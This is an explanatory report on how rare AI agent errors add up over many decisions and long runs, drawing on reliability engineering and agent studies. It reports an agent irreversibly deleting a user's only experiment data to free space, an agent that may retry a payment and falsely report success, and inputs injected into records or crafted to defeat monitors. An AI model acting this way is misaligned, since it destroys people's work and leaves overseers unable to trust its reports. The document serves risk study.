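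These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and actual use may fall well short of them. Delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips idle, and companies will need others to train new models. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they conservatively assume that only 20 percent of the computing power runs models for paying customers. On that assumption, the most capable agents would match 28 to 140 million full-time workers, so their total hours might be lower than those of American knowledge workers or somewhat higher. Li and Bye also leave open whether there will be enough demand for so many agents, and if there isn't, the agents will make fewer decisions.

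## How an error rate turns into a number of harms

Premise 3 needs two numbers: the expected number of harms, for damage that people can repair, and the chance of at least one harm, for catastrophes. Both come from the same p and n but require different assumptions.

### The expected number and the chance of at least one

If each decision scores 1 when it causes harm and 0 when it doesn't, its average score is p, the probability that it causes harm. The total score over n decisions is the number of harms, so the expected number of harms is np.

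Because p counts only harmful errors, it depends on both how often the agent errs and what share of its errors get past the checks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. The product of the first two factors is p. If an agent errs once in 10,000 decisions and its checks stop 999 of every 1,000 errors, p is one in ten million. Halving either the error rate or the share of errors that get through would halve the expected loss.

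The chance that one decision does no harm is 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n decisions do no harm is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative probability, the chance of at least one harm, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the cumulative probability is close to 1 − e^(−np) and depends almost entirely on the product np.

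When np is 1, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. It is below 100 percent because the harms aren't spread evenly. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, then among many batches of a million decisions, about 37 percent would contain no harm, 37 percent exactly one, 18 percent two, and 8 percent three or more. The average is still one harm per batch because the batches with several harms offset those with none.

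A model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each, would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on more than a third of days. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers to show why rare failures matter at scale. It approximates the chance of at least one harmful output a day by np, the number of queries times the chance of harm on each, which would make a harmful output certain every day. That approximation works only when np is far below 1, and here np equals 1. The paper's larger point is still right, since the chance of at least one harmful output in a week would be 99.9 percent.

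Each cell below gives the expected number of harms and, in brackets, the chance of at least one if errors are independent.

| Error rate p | 1,000 decisions | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 (9.5%) | 100 (over 99.99%) | 10,000 (over 99.99%) | 100,000 (over 99.99%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 (1%) | 10 (over 99.99%) | 1,000 (over 99.99%) | 10,000 (over 99.99%) |
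| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 (0.1%) | 1 (63%) | 100 (over 99.99%) | 1,000 (over 99.99%) |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 10 (over 99.99%) | 100 (over 99.99%) |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 (0.001%) | 0.01 (1%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (over 99.99%) |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 (0.0001%) | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) |

If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million decisions will cause one harm on average, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. A system with a one-in-10,000 chance of harm per decision has a 9.5 percent chance of causing at least one harm over a thousand decisions. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance per decision has the same 9.5 percent risk over 100 million decisions, because it is 100,000 times less likely to cause harm each time but makes 100,000 times as many decisions.

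### The error rate needed for a given risk

The formula can also be solved for the error rate. If c is the largest acceptable chance of a catastrophe over n decisions, the error rate p must be no higher than 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), which is almost exactly c/n when c is small. For a 1 percent chance over a billion decisions, p can be at most about 0.01 divided by a billion, or one in 100 billion.

Anthropic's internal agents made about a billion decisions in August 2026, so a fleet of that size would reach the 1 percent limit in a month. To stay within it for a year, the fleet would need an error rate of about one in 1.2 trillion decisions. Vance's rough figure for human drivers is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. At that rate, the chance of at least one fatal error in a billion decisions would be 9.5 percent.

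Some people would want the risk lower still. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment. If the deployment involves a billion decisions, the chance per decision can average only about one in a trillion. But the paper uses "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which hardly any single command by an office agent could cause.

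The required error rate is less strict if it applies only to decisions that could cause the catastrophe. Suppose one decision in a million could cause it. A billion decisions would then include 1,000 dangerous ones, and an error rate of one in 100,000 on those would keep the total risk at 1 percent. But somebody has to know which 1,000 they are. Showing by testing that a system has reached either rate is a separate difficulty.

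### When errors come together

The expected number of harms is np whether or not errors are independent, because averages simply add. Two dice total seven on average even if someone has rigged them to land on the same number every time. The cumulative probability has no such protection. In this invented example, a million decisions each carry a one-in-a-million risk, and only the link between the errors changes:

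| How the errors occur | Expected harms | Chance of at least one | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| In groups of 1,000 that fail together | 1 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| All together or not at all | 1 | 0.0001% | 1 million |

Correlation of this kind doesn't change the average number of harms, but it makes them more likely to happen together. It also lowers the chance that any happen at all. That is an improvement if one catastrophe is as bad as a thousand, but for most harms the lower chance doesn't make up for the clustering. A hospital that could treat one wrongly medicated patient a day for years might be unable to treat a thousand in one morning.

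Errors in an AI fleet are likely to cluster because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. When Abnormal AI's agents reuse one verdict for everyone who received the same email, any error applies to all of those recipients. Human workers also share training and habits, though presumably to a lesser degree.

Correlation between checks, like that between Swain and Guttmann's two checkers, raises p and therefore np. With three checks that each miss one error in 100, p is 10,000 times higher if they all miss the same errors than if they miss them independently. Clymer and colleagues list ways that an agent and the AI models monitoring it could all fail at once. The monitoring models might miss the same errors because developers trained them on similar data, or one cleverly written input might both mislead the agent and disable the monitoring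 models. Training the monitoring models on different data could reduce the errors they share, and developers could test whether it did.

### Errors concentrated in a few situations

So far, p has been the same for every decision, but in practice some situations are much harder than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability of producing a harmful output. The expected number of harms is then the sum of these probabilities, S, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ). If every probability is small, this chance is still close to 1 − e^(−S). For a given average, uneven error rates therefore have very little effect on the expected number of harms or the chance of at least one, but they may make the average hard to estimate.

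An average failure rate of one in a million can mean that every situation carries that risk, or that one situation in a million always causes a failure and the rest never do. In the second case, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen situations would have a 0.1 percent chance of including a bad one, while a billion decisions would include about 1,000 of them.

Ordinary software is close to the second case. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program that fails on a given input will always fail on it, and the chance lies in which inputs arrive. Language models usually add a second source of chance by picking their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

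Angell and colleagues measured this on five fairly small open models, using 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer almost always looks safe on a single try, but over 10,000 tries np is 1, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

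They also had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to it was about one in eight million. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28 percent. If one person in a thousand used that wording and everyone else used the original, the average rate would be about 2,000 times the original's, and nearly all the harmful answers would go to that one person in a thousand. The lowest estimates are probably rough, since even 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate of one in eight million, but that imprecision can't explain such a large increase.

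Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents and measured how likely several Claude models were to give particular harmful answers. As they drew more queries, the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query rose fairly predictably, so larger deployments tended to include worse queries. A few bad queries often accounted for much of the risk. But in some simulated deployments, many small probabilities added up to a high chance of at least one harmful answer, even when no single query was likely to produce one.

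The largest of those simulated deployments had 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular chatbot handles in a day. Most requests in both studies also came from someone seeking a harmful answer, so the rates don't apply to honest mistakes. Honest mistakes may well be sensitive to wording too, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents did worse on ordinary tasks when the tasks were reworded.

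If error rates are uneven and an agent can recognize the few situations where it is likely to fail, it can hand those to a person and avoid most of its harmful errors. Agents that ask a mentor for help are meant to work this way. This doesn't help an agent with the same small risk everywhere, because it has no particular situation to hand over. Uneven error rates also create a problem, because people choose what to ask an AI system, and anyone who finds an input that causes an error can send it again or share it. An average error rate measured on past inputs may therefore be much too low for future ones.

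### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Safety engineers dealt with exposure long before AI agents existed. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics or software. It rates the reliability of safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high, from level 1 to level 4, the highest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the measure of failure depends on how often a function has to act. If that is at most once a year, which counts as low demand, engineers use the average probability of a dangerous failure each time the function has to act. For functions that act more often or continuously, they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

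| Safety integrity level | Low demand: failures per demand | High or continuous demand: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

In low-demand mode, the rate of hazards is the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand, according to an explanation from the standard's publisher in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* This is np again, with n as the number of demands in a year. It holds only if the safety function is sufficiently independent of the equipment it protects, since a shared fault could both cause the emergency and disable the protection.

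Suppose a factory will accept one accident in 500 years. If the safety function has to act once every ten years, it may fail on one demand in 50, which is level 1. If it has to act every year, it may fail on only one demand in 500, so the same component needs level 2.

Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* compares safety functions needed once a year with ones needed every hour. With one demand a year, functions that only just meet levels 1, 2 and 3 would allow one accident every 10, 100 and 1,000 years respectively. With a demand every hour, the same failure probabilities would allow one about every 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. A failure rate per demand that is excellent for a smoke alarm would be inadequate for a machine guard that acts all day, so the standard uses failures per hour for functions that are called on often. A level 3 function with hourly demands may have at most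 one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or roughly one in ten million demands, compared with one in a thousand demands for a level 3 function needed once a year.

An AI agent that acts on its own looks more like continuous control than a smoke alarm. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples of continuous operation, where a dangerous failure leads straight to a hazard unless something else intervenes. At the pace of Anthropic's internal fleet, one agent makes about 45 decisions an hour. To meet the standard's weakest per-hour requirement, less than one harmful error in 100,000 hours, it would need an error rate below one in 4.5 million decisions. The whole fleet makes about 1.3 million decisions an hour, so to meet the same limit as a single system it would need a rate below about one in 134 billion.

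Nobody requires this of research and programming agents, and most of their mistakes are far less serious than a furnace explosion. The standard's low-demand figure also measures something slightly different from p. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the figure concerns whether a function is available when needed, while a program can be available and still do the wrong thing. AI agents usually fail in the second way.

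### A million actions at once or in sequence

If a fleet of AI agents takes a million actions and one in 10,000 does harm, the expected number of harms is 100. This is true whether a million copies act at once or one agent takes the actions in sequence, provided that the chance of harm stays constant and all million actions go ahead. When the actions happen in sequence, however, people can notice the first harm and stop the rest. If they stop the agent immediately, there is only one harm. If it takes another 10,000 actions before they stop it, they can expect one more. When all the actions happen at once, people can't prevent any of the other harms by reacting to the first.

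If the run is long enough for a first harm to occur, the expected total is about 1 plus p times the number of decisions made between that harm and the system stopping. Real fleets combine the two patterns, with many copies that each work through a sequence of decisions. If Anthropic's fleet had an invented harmful error rate of one in 100,000, waiting an hour after the first harm to stop it would add about 13 expected harms. The same delay for one of its agents working alone would add about 0.0005.

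Srivastava and Sah illustrate the danger with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, or nearly $10 million a minute. If the losses came at a steady pace, stopping the system after five minutes would have saved about $390 million without making its decisions any more accurate.

A developer can release a system in stages, first to a few users or for short runs, so that some of the exposure comes in sequence instead of in parallel. Clymer and colleagues argue that this gives developers time to notice independent failures becoming more common before too many happen together. Correlated failures may come without this warning. If every copy mishandles some new situation, a small trial that doesn't include that situation won't reveal the problem, and the full fleet may then encounter it all at once.

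Stopping an AI after its first harmful error is too late if that error is catastrophic. If errors are independent and nobody intervenes before the first one, the chance of at least one error is the same whether a million actions are taken in sequence or all at once. Taking them in sequence is safer only if smaller mistakes or near misses come first and somebody acts on them.

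## How risk grows during a long, unbroken run

The simplest formulas for cumulative risk treat every decision alike. They may not suit one agent that works on the same job for hours, because a mistake at step 10 can stay in its notes or files and spoil step 200. The risk in such a run depends on the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, the cumulative risk depends only on the total number of steps. If the hazard rises as the run goes on, one long run is riskier than several short ones with the same total number of steps.

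Most of the evidence concerns failed tasks, not harmful errors, so it is a better guide to how risk grows during a run than to how much harm to expect.

### The half-life model

Suppose a job needs N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of an all-correct run is 0.99^N, which falls below one half at 69 steps and is below 1 percent by 500. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this only as a baseline, since an agent that repairs its mistakes can succeed without getting every step right.

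The best-known measurements of success on longer tasks come from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared models' success rates on 170 tasks, mostly in software, security and machine learning, with the time people need for the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 15 minutes. The study had too little data to measure a 95 percent horizon with any confidence. Newer models manage much longer tasks.

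Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50 percent horizon is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is then (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

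The model predicts an 80 percent horizon 0.32 times as long as the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 19 minutes, reasonably close to the measured 15. Across the six agents Ord compared, the model fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

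Under the half-life model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. The 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the half-life, and each additional nine of reliability divides it by ten. An agent with a half-life of eight hours could do tasks that take a person seven minutes with 99 percent reliability. To fail only once in a million tasks, it could only do tasks that take a person 0.04 seconds. That is far outside anything METR measured, but a fleet that makes millions of decisions needs reliability of that order.

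### Does the hazard change as a task goes on?

Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, where the chance of success at length t is e^(−(t/s)^k). The number s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls as the task goes on (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1). The fitted k was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most, which convinced Ord that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

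A falling hazard makes short tasks riskier for a given 50 percent horizon, because more of the failures come early. With a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and k at 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 25 seconds, compared with seven minutes under a constant hazard. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times longer. Nobody can tell from these data which curve is right, so Ord calls horizons at 99 percent reliability "deeply uncertain".

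The hazard may also appear to fall because easy and hard tasks are pooled. In an invented example, half of an agent's jobs carry a 10 percent chance of failure at every step and the other half carry 1 percent, so the average hazard at the start is 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, most of the hard jobs have failed and most of the easy ones are still running. The average hazard among the jobs still running is then 2.2 percent, although the hazard within each job never changed. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

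Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if tasks may differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 is compatible with any true value of k from 0.6 upwards, including values above 1. The horizon curve alone therefore can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard changes during a run, because every run shares that task's difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two separate runs of one-hour tasks both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If it rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh first hour, so both short runs succeed more often than the single long one. Zhao applied this test to METR's published repeated runs and found no sign of a falling hazard for any model, and some evidence of a rising one for the five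 strongest models in METR's older data.

That evidence is fragile. It assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that runs of the same task fail independently. In METR's newer data, the result disappears for all ten of the strongest models if the analysis includes only tasks where METR timed people doing the work rather than estimating the time. Even a real rise might mean only that long tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, since no task in the data appears at two lengths. Ord's original constant hazard is still a usable first approximation, but the horizon data don't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

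Although people tire over a long shift, their success rate in METR's data falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about 50 percent of the time at an hour and a half and more than 20 percent at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would have predicted 6 percent. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but the same pattern would appear if the group mixed people of different ability, each with a constant hazard.

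### After the first mistake

Step-by-step records of agents show more directly what happens inside a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human labelers marked where each run first went wrong. AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs into 78 types. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45 percent of these mistakes, and planning errors made up 24 percent. Most of the faulty actions resulted from an earlier error.

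Agents rarely correct their first mistake. In runs that contained a mistake, they went on to solve the task only 30.5 percent of the time, and in 38.5 percent of those runs they never noticed the mistake. When nothing visibly broke, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

One wrong step also made another much more likely. In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. A string of good steps doesn't mean that an agent has recovered, because it can act sensibly on a false assumption for a long time. In 84 percent of the failed runs, the last step looked correct. A model in which each step depends only on the one before it would miss this. In that model, the software agents' errors would come in bursts lasting 1.7 steps on average,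 after which the agent would be back to its normal error rate.

Task difficulty may again explain some of this jump, since hard tasks produce more mistakes of every kind. Wang and colleagues review two studies that address this objection. In one, experimenters gave models all the knowledge and plans they needed but inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier steps. The models then became less accurate. The other study compared repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models. After an agent made a tool call that departed from the usual route, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. The insertion experiment is better evidence that errors cause further errors, because the experimenters chose where to put the errors.

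Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using a language model to trace each failure to its source. The error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents hardly ever acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, and no human has yet checked the language model's annotations against a second opinion.

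### A model with errors and repairs

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show why repair matters so much. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, an error enters a clean run with probability q. In a contaminated run, the agent repairs the error with probability r, the error causes failure with probability b, and otherwise the run stays contaminated.

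With the illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, if the agent never repairs anything, the chance that the run is still clean after 100 steps is 0.97^100, or 4.8 percent. The chance that it is contaminated but hasn't failed yet is 6.2 percent, so the run survives with a probability of 11 percent.

Now let the agent repair a contaminated run with probability 0.25 at each step. Repair is five times as likely as failure, so only one error in six ends in failure. The chance of surviving 100 steps rises to 64 percent, although the agent makes errors just as often in a clean run as before. Halving the rate of new errors would have helped less:

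| New errors per step (q) | Repairs per step (r) | Chance of surviving 100 steps | Hazard late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 11% | about 3% per step |
| 0.015 | 0 | 31% | about 1.5% per step |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 64% | about 0.5% per step |
| 0.015 | 0.25 | 79% | about 0.2% per step |

The hazard rises in this model even though q, r and b never change. A run that starts clean can't fail on its first step, and its chance of failing on the second is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15 percent. The agent becomes more likely to be carrying an error as the run goes on, and without repair the hazard climbs towards 3 percent per step. With repair, it levels off at 0.46 percent within about ten steps. The run then behaves much as Ord's half-life model predicts, so a long enough run still fails. Even the agent with r at 0.25 has about a 1 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

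If errors build up in this way, shorter runs are safer. Without repair, ten separate runs of ten steps would have a 57 percent chance of all succeeding, compared with 11 percent for one run of 100 steps. Shorter runs help only if each one starts free of earlier errors, which is hard to ensure. In Wang and colleagues' sample, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in something like the plan or the instructions, and a restarted agent would have repeated it.

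### Damage that a fresh start doesn't remove

An error can also survive a restart by remaining in the work itself. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents were at most a few thousand words long, and the model also received some related files it didn't need.

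Every task in their test was a pair of edits, the second of which undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers. They chained ten such round trips, making 20 edits, and began a new session for each edit, carrying over only the document. For each field, they wrote a program to compare documents that ignores harmless changes, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but penalizes a change from 200 g to 800 g.

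After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost an average of 50 percent of the content. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about 25 percent on average. Most models handled Python code almost perfectly, but the best one kept at least 98 percent of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code made the results slightly worse, though better-designed tools might have helped.

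The losses accumulated but did not accelerate. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percentage points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the tenth. If it had kept losing content at the first round trip's rate, it would have retained 56 percent after ten, but it retained 71.5 percent. Pooling may also explain part of this slowdown, if fragile documents lose most of their content early and sturdy ones lose little at any stage. The researchers also had to repeat some edits, and there may have been less left to damage the second time. So Laban and colleagues give good evidence that damage accumulates over a long workflow, but not that each edit is more dangerous than the last.

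Accumulating errors are a problem for someone who hands over documents and doesn't read every line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 3 percent after two edits might pass for carelessness, but its loss of 19 percent after 20 could make a ledger useless. Short trials also ranked some models misleadingly. GPT-5 scored 91.5 percent after two edits and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1, but they finished at 48.3 and 64.1 percent.

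### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence that long runs can succeed is a run of more than a million steps with no errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models given the whole puzzle usually failed with more than five or six disks, which is only a few dozen moves.

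Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent that saw only what it needed for that step, so a long history could not distract or mislead it. Several agents answered each step independently, and the system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. The system also threw out any response with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong has often got the reasoning wrong too.

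If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the lead in votes needed to win. With p at 0.99, a lead of two would still leave about 107 wrong moves in the whole puzzle. A lead of three would leave about one, with a 34 percent chance of a perfect run. A lead of four would raise that chance to 99 percent and take an average of just over four votes per move. With voting, a model that gets one step in a hundred wrong can therefore finish a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small, cheap models were good enough.

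Voting can do this because it removes errors before they take effect. It keeps the hazard very low and constant, since each new agent starts from a position already chosen by vote. Laban and colleagues' models also started fresh at each edit, but nothing stopped a damaged document from passing to the next session.

The method requires somebody to divide the job into small steps in advance, and there must be a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Comparing answers is easy for a puzzle move but difficult for a legal letter or a refund decision, where several different answers may be acceptable and no simple check can pick the right one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but then that model's errors would matter too.

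Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Suppose one unusual position misleads the model, and it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Voting until one answer leads by four would then pick the right answer only 16 percent of the time, which is worse than asking once. A single step like this would probably ruin the run, however reliable the other million were. Asking more copies of the same model doesn't help with a mistake they all share. Throwing out suspicious responses helps only with shared mistakes that show up in the form of the answer.

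The Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well because every position has one known best move and a short program can solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the puzzle to test reliability over many steps. Their result still shows that long AI runs don't inevitably fail. Most office work isn't yet divided into steps that fit the method, though parts of it, such as copying figures from one form to another, might be.

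### Failed tasks and harmful actions

In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system. The agents gave a wrong answer or no answer inside a test environment, and nobody was harmed. An agent can therefore have a high hazard of failure and a very low hazard of harm.

In the three-state model, b can stand for the chance that an uncorrected error does harm, which is probably much lower for an agent that only drafts text than for one that makes payments. With q at 0.03 and r at 0.25, lowering b from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces the chance of harm within 100 steps from 36 percent to 5 percent.

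Harm can also occur in runs that succeed. The safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and three-quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The agent still passed the task's test. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were short of space or other resources, so the risk of harm may rise even while an agent is making good progress. This pattern is tentative because there were few cases and the AI judges often disagreed about them.

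Tests in tidy environments may also understate both kinds of hazard. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), researchers took tasks in simulated everyday apps and added four complications:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- A record that the agent reads contains an instruction to do something else.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
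- A tool returns an error without showing whether the action went through.

With all four present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 percent. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest, fell from 96.6 to 56.0 percent. Few real tasks would contain all four at once, but an agent that runs for weeks is likely to meet each eventually. The unclear error message can turn a small fault into harm especially easily. If a payment has gone through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again without checking will pay twice, and may then report that it has finished the job.

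## What "no worse than the mentor" guarantees over a long deployment

An agent that hands unfamiliar situations to a mentor might avoid many of the errors that build up during a long run. Researchers have proved theorems about such agents that are precise enough to show what happens when the mentor makes mistakes at a human rate and the agent runs for longer or in more copies. The papers contain few numerical examples, so the calculations below use invented values and do not come from the papers.

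### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent judges a plan by its worst case across a set of models of the world, and a number β determines how many models are in the set. The agent updates its degree of belief in each model as it goes. It adds models to the set, starting with the most probable, until together they account for more than a share β of its belief. If β is 0.95, the agent is 95 percent pessimistic.

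To decide whether the mentor would do clearly better, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, with probability proportional to its belief in each, and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It defers to the real mentor if that reward exceeds the agent's own best worst-case value by more than a random margin.

In the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's (Corollary 6), and the chance that the agent asks for help falls to zero (Corollary 7). Value means the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Neither corollary bounds how long this takes, so a deployment could end before the agent comes close to the mentor's level. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but nobody can prove a general limit on regret (the shortfall against a benchmark policy) in environments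 that may contain traps.

Corollary 6 also compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent already caught in a trap can do as well as the mentor in this kind of comparison, because nobody could do better from inside the trap. Protection against catastrophe has to come from a separate result.

### A bound that covers a whole lifetime

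That result, Theorem 11, concerns any event that has never happened in the agent's history, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never take the action that makes the event happen for the first time. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even be able to recognize it.

The proof uses an imaginary "doom model", which matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish it from the true model. As long as the doom model is among the models the agent keeps, an action that triggers the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

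The agent can go wrong only if its belief in the doom model falls to 1 − β or lower. A run of misleading observations could cause this, but the chance that the belief ever shrinks to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred, and the same holds for any other factor. This gives a simple limit:

chance that the agent ever causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / w

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the doom model. (Cohen and Hutter write w as a product of two terms.) The formula doesn't include the horizon, so the limit is the same for a thousand steps as for a trillion. With a constant hazard, however small, harm would become almost certain over a long enough run.

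Keeping the lifetime risk low requires extreme caution. If w is one in a million and the designer wants a lifetime risk of at most 1 in 10,000, 1 − β must be one in ten billion. The agent must then plan for nearly every possibility it can conceive of, and there is no proven limit on how long it will keep asking for help.

### What the lifetime bound leaves out

The bound does not cover actions that the mentor chooses. This would hardly matter if the agent asked the mentor only a few times, but Corollary 7 does not limit the total number of requests. If the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about two million times over a trillion steps. A mentor with a harmful error rate of one in a million would then be expected to cause about two harms.

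The guarantee for an event ends once that event has happened. The doom model predicted zero reward from then on, but real rewards in this framework are always above zero, so the next reward refutes it. This doesn't matter for a disaster that ends everything, but a fatal prescribing error can happen many times in the same hospital. Treating "a second fatal error" as a separate unprecedented event, with its own doom model, partly solves this. However, the agent's beliefs in all these models can't add up to more than 1, so its belief in the doom model for a hundredth or thousandth error must eventually become tiny. For any fixed β, the bound then stops being informative.

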